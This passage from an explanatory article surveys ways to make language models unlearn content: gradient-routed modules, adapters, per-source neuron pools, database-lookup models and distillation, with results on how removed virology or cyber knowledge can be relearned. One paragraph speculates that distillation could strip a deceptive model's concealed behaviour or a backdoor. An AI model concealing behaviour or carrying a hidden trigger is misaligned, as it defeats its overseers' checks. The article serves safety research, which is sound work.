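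The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's performance was close to that of models trained separately on filtered data, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Further training on about half a million tokens mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied to a finished model, but GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did.

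The separation is incomplete, partly by design. In these experiments, training on text about a sensitive subject updated that subject's module every time and the shared weights half the time. Updating the shared weights more often makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but the model also retains more of the subject when the module is off.

Removing a module also leaves whatever the model learned about the subject from other text. In an earlier test on children's stories with 48 topics, a model with one topic's module removed still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model would after 61 per cent of its training. A model that had never seen those stories did as well as an ordinary model would after 65 per cent. Most of this remaining ability is probably general knowledge of how stories go, which the removal was not meant to erase.

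Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler design. They trained a model on general text alone, froze its weights and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. This worked about as well as GRAM when every document had a label, and the sensitive documents never changed the shared weights. But unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. The adapter design also removed much less knowledge when only half the training data had labels. Performance on the removed subjects then matched that of a model trained normally with 85 per cent of the compute, the same as with filtering, compared with 60 per cent for GRAM.

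FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation trains its own expert module alongside a copy of a public model whose weights stay fixed, and the developers later combine the modules. An organisation can withdraw its data by withdrawing its module, but this doesn't remove the same information if the public model also learned it from its own training data.

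Removing a module can completely fail to erase a subject if the rest of the network has learned that subject from unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, in which labelled forest stories passed through one expert and all other stories through another. Unless every forest story had a label, removing the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from far more text overall. Absorption can't happen in this design because the two experts never work on the same text.

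Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each with only the virology module switched on, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, GRAM fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, perhaps because large models learn more subject-specific material that they cannot pick up from general text. However, Roland and colleagues did only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and the virology score at 5 billion did not fit the trend, which they attribute to GRAM's settings.

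### A place for each source or fact

A clinic that may have to delete any patient's data needs more than four modules, or even the 20 that Roland and colleagues tried on children's stories. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network divided by source instead of subject. Each layer has a group of shared neurons for general abilities and a pool of neurons for memorised content. A formula turns the identifier of each source, such as a web page, into a fixed, random-looking selection of neurons from the pool. These are the only ones in the pool that are active when the network trains on that source. To delete a source, the developer sets the weights of its neurons to zero.

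This design doesn't require anyone to predict which subjects will be sensitive. When the researchers switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most of the facts that appeared only in that article. A fact that appears in several articles would presumably survive, because the other articles' neurons or the shared neurons could also store it.

The selections also overlap. If each source uses 5 per cent of the pool and there are 1,000 sources, each neuron serves about 50 of them. Permanently deleting one source therefore removes a little of what many others stored. Random selection spreads this damage over unrelated sources, which is probably better than concentrating it on similar ones.

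Another way is to keep facts out of the weights. Limited memory language models, introduced in 2025, do this. Before training, a program finds factual details in the text and inserts a database lookup in front of each one. The loss function skips the detail itself, so the model is trained to write the lookup "Ann, address" but not to memorise "12 Elm Street". An engineer can then delete the address from the database as she would from an expert system's file. In the audit described earlier, a model of this type almost never produced a deleted answer from its weights.

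Information can still reach the weights if the program misses it, for example when someone gives directions to their house in a story. The model may also infer a deleted fact from other entries. A database can hold facts that fit in a field, such as an address, but not a skill such as working out where people live from scattered clues.

### Copying the answers into a new network

A developer who has already trained an ordinary model would have to retrain it from scratch to use any of these designs. The developer can instead make the model unlearn the unwanted content and then train a new network to copy its outputs, which is called distillation. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers behind the 2025 paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, explains why the new network matters.

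The researchers trained one model on both wanted and unwanted material, and another, called the oracle, on the wanted material alone. They then trained two student models to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from the first model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle's outputs almost exactly. But when the researchers trained them on the unwanted material, the student that had started from the first model's weights quickly recovered the unwanted skill, while the other learned it as slowly as the oracle did.

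This is strong evidence that better training targets alone won't remove a skill, because no practical unlearning method has a target as good as the oracle. The student with the old weights would pass the retraining standard if tested only on its outputs. According to the post, training only suppressed the skill in the old weights, whereas the new network never built it.

The developer has no oracle and must use an unlearned model as the teacher. The teacher's outputs need to be free of the unwanted information, because a student can learn an address that the teacher gives out only occasionally. Hidden behaviours may be easier to remove. The post speculates that a student of a deceptive model would learn the good behaviour it displays but not the behaviour it conceals. This could also work for a backdoor, provided that none of the prompts used for copying contains the trigger.

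The main drawback is the amount of computing required, since the new network has to relearn everything worth keeping. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reduces this by adding random noise to the unlearned model's weights and using the damaged copy as the student. More noise makes the unwanted skill harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the resulting network resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computing used for retraining, still far more than the few steps that most unlearning methods take. The post argues that robust removal with little computing is probably impossible in ordinary networks. However, for companies that already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, unlearning first would add little expense.

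### Choosing what to separate

All these methods except distillation require decisions before training. A developer using gradient routing has to know that virology might need to be removed and be able to recognise it in billions of documents. Absorption makes labelling mistakes less harmful, but the developer still needs labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 per cent of the target text, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it would have removed more than 8 per cent of the training data. A habit that nobody noticed until after release, such as giving out addresses to anyone who asks, would have no module to remove.

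Skills are probably harder to separate than facts, though these experiments don't compare the two directly. A fact may come from a single document, whereas a skill such as designing a pathogen draws on ordinary biology that doctors and students need. The 38 per cent penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science gives some idea of the effect on related subjects. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate wanted and unwanted abilities cleanly when they overlap a lot. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as they can with filtered models.

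Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They tested their models right after the models had learned from general text, before the stages that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.
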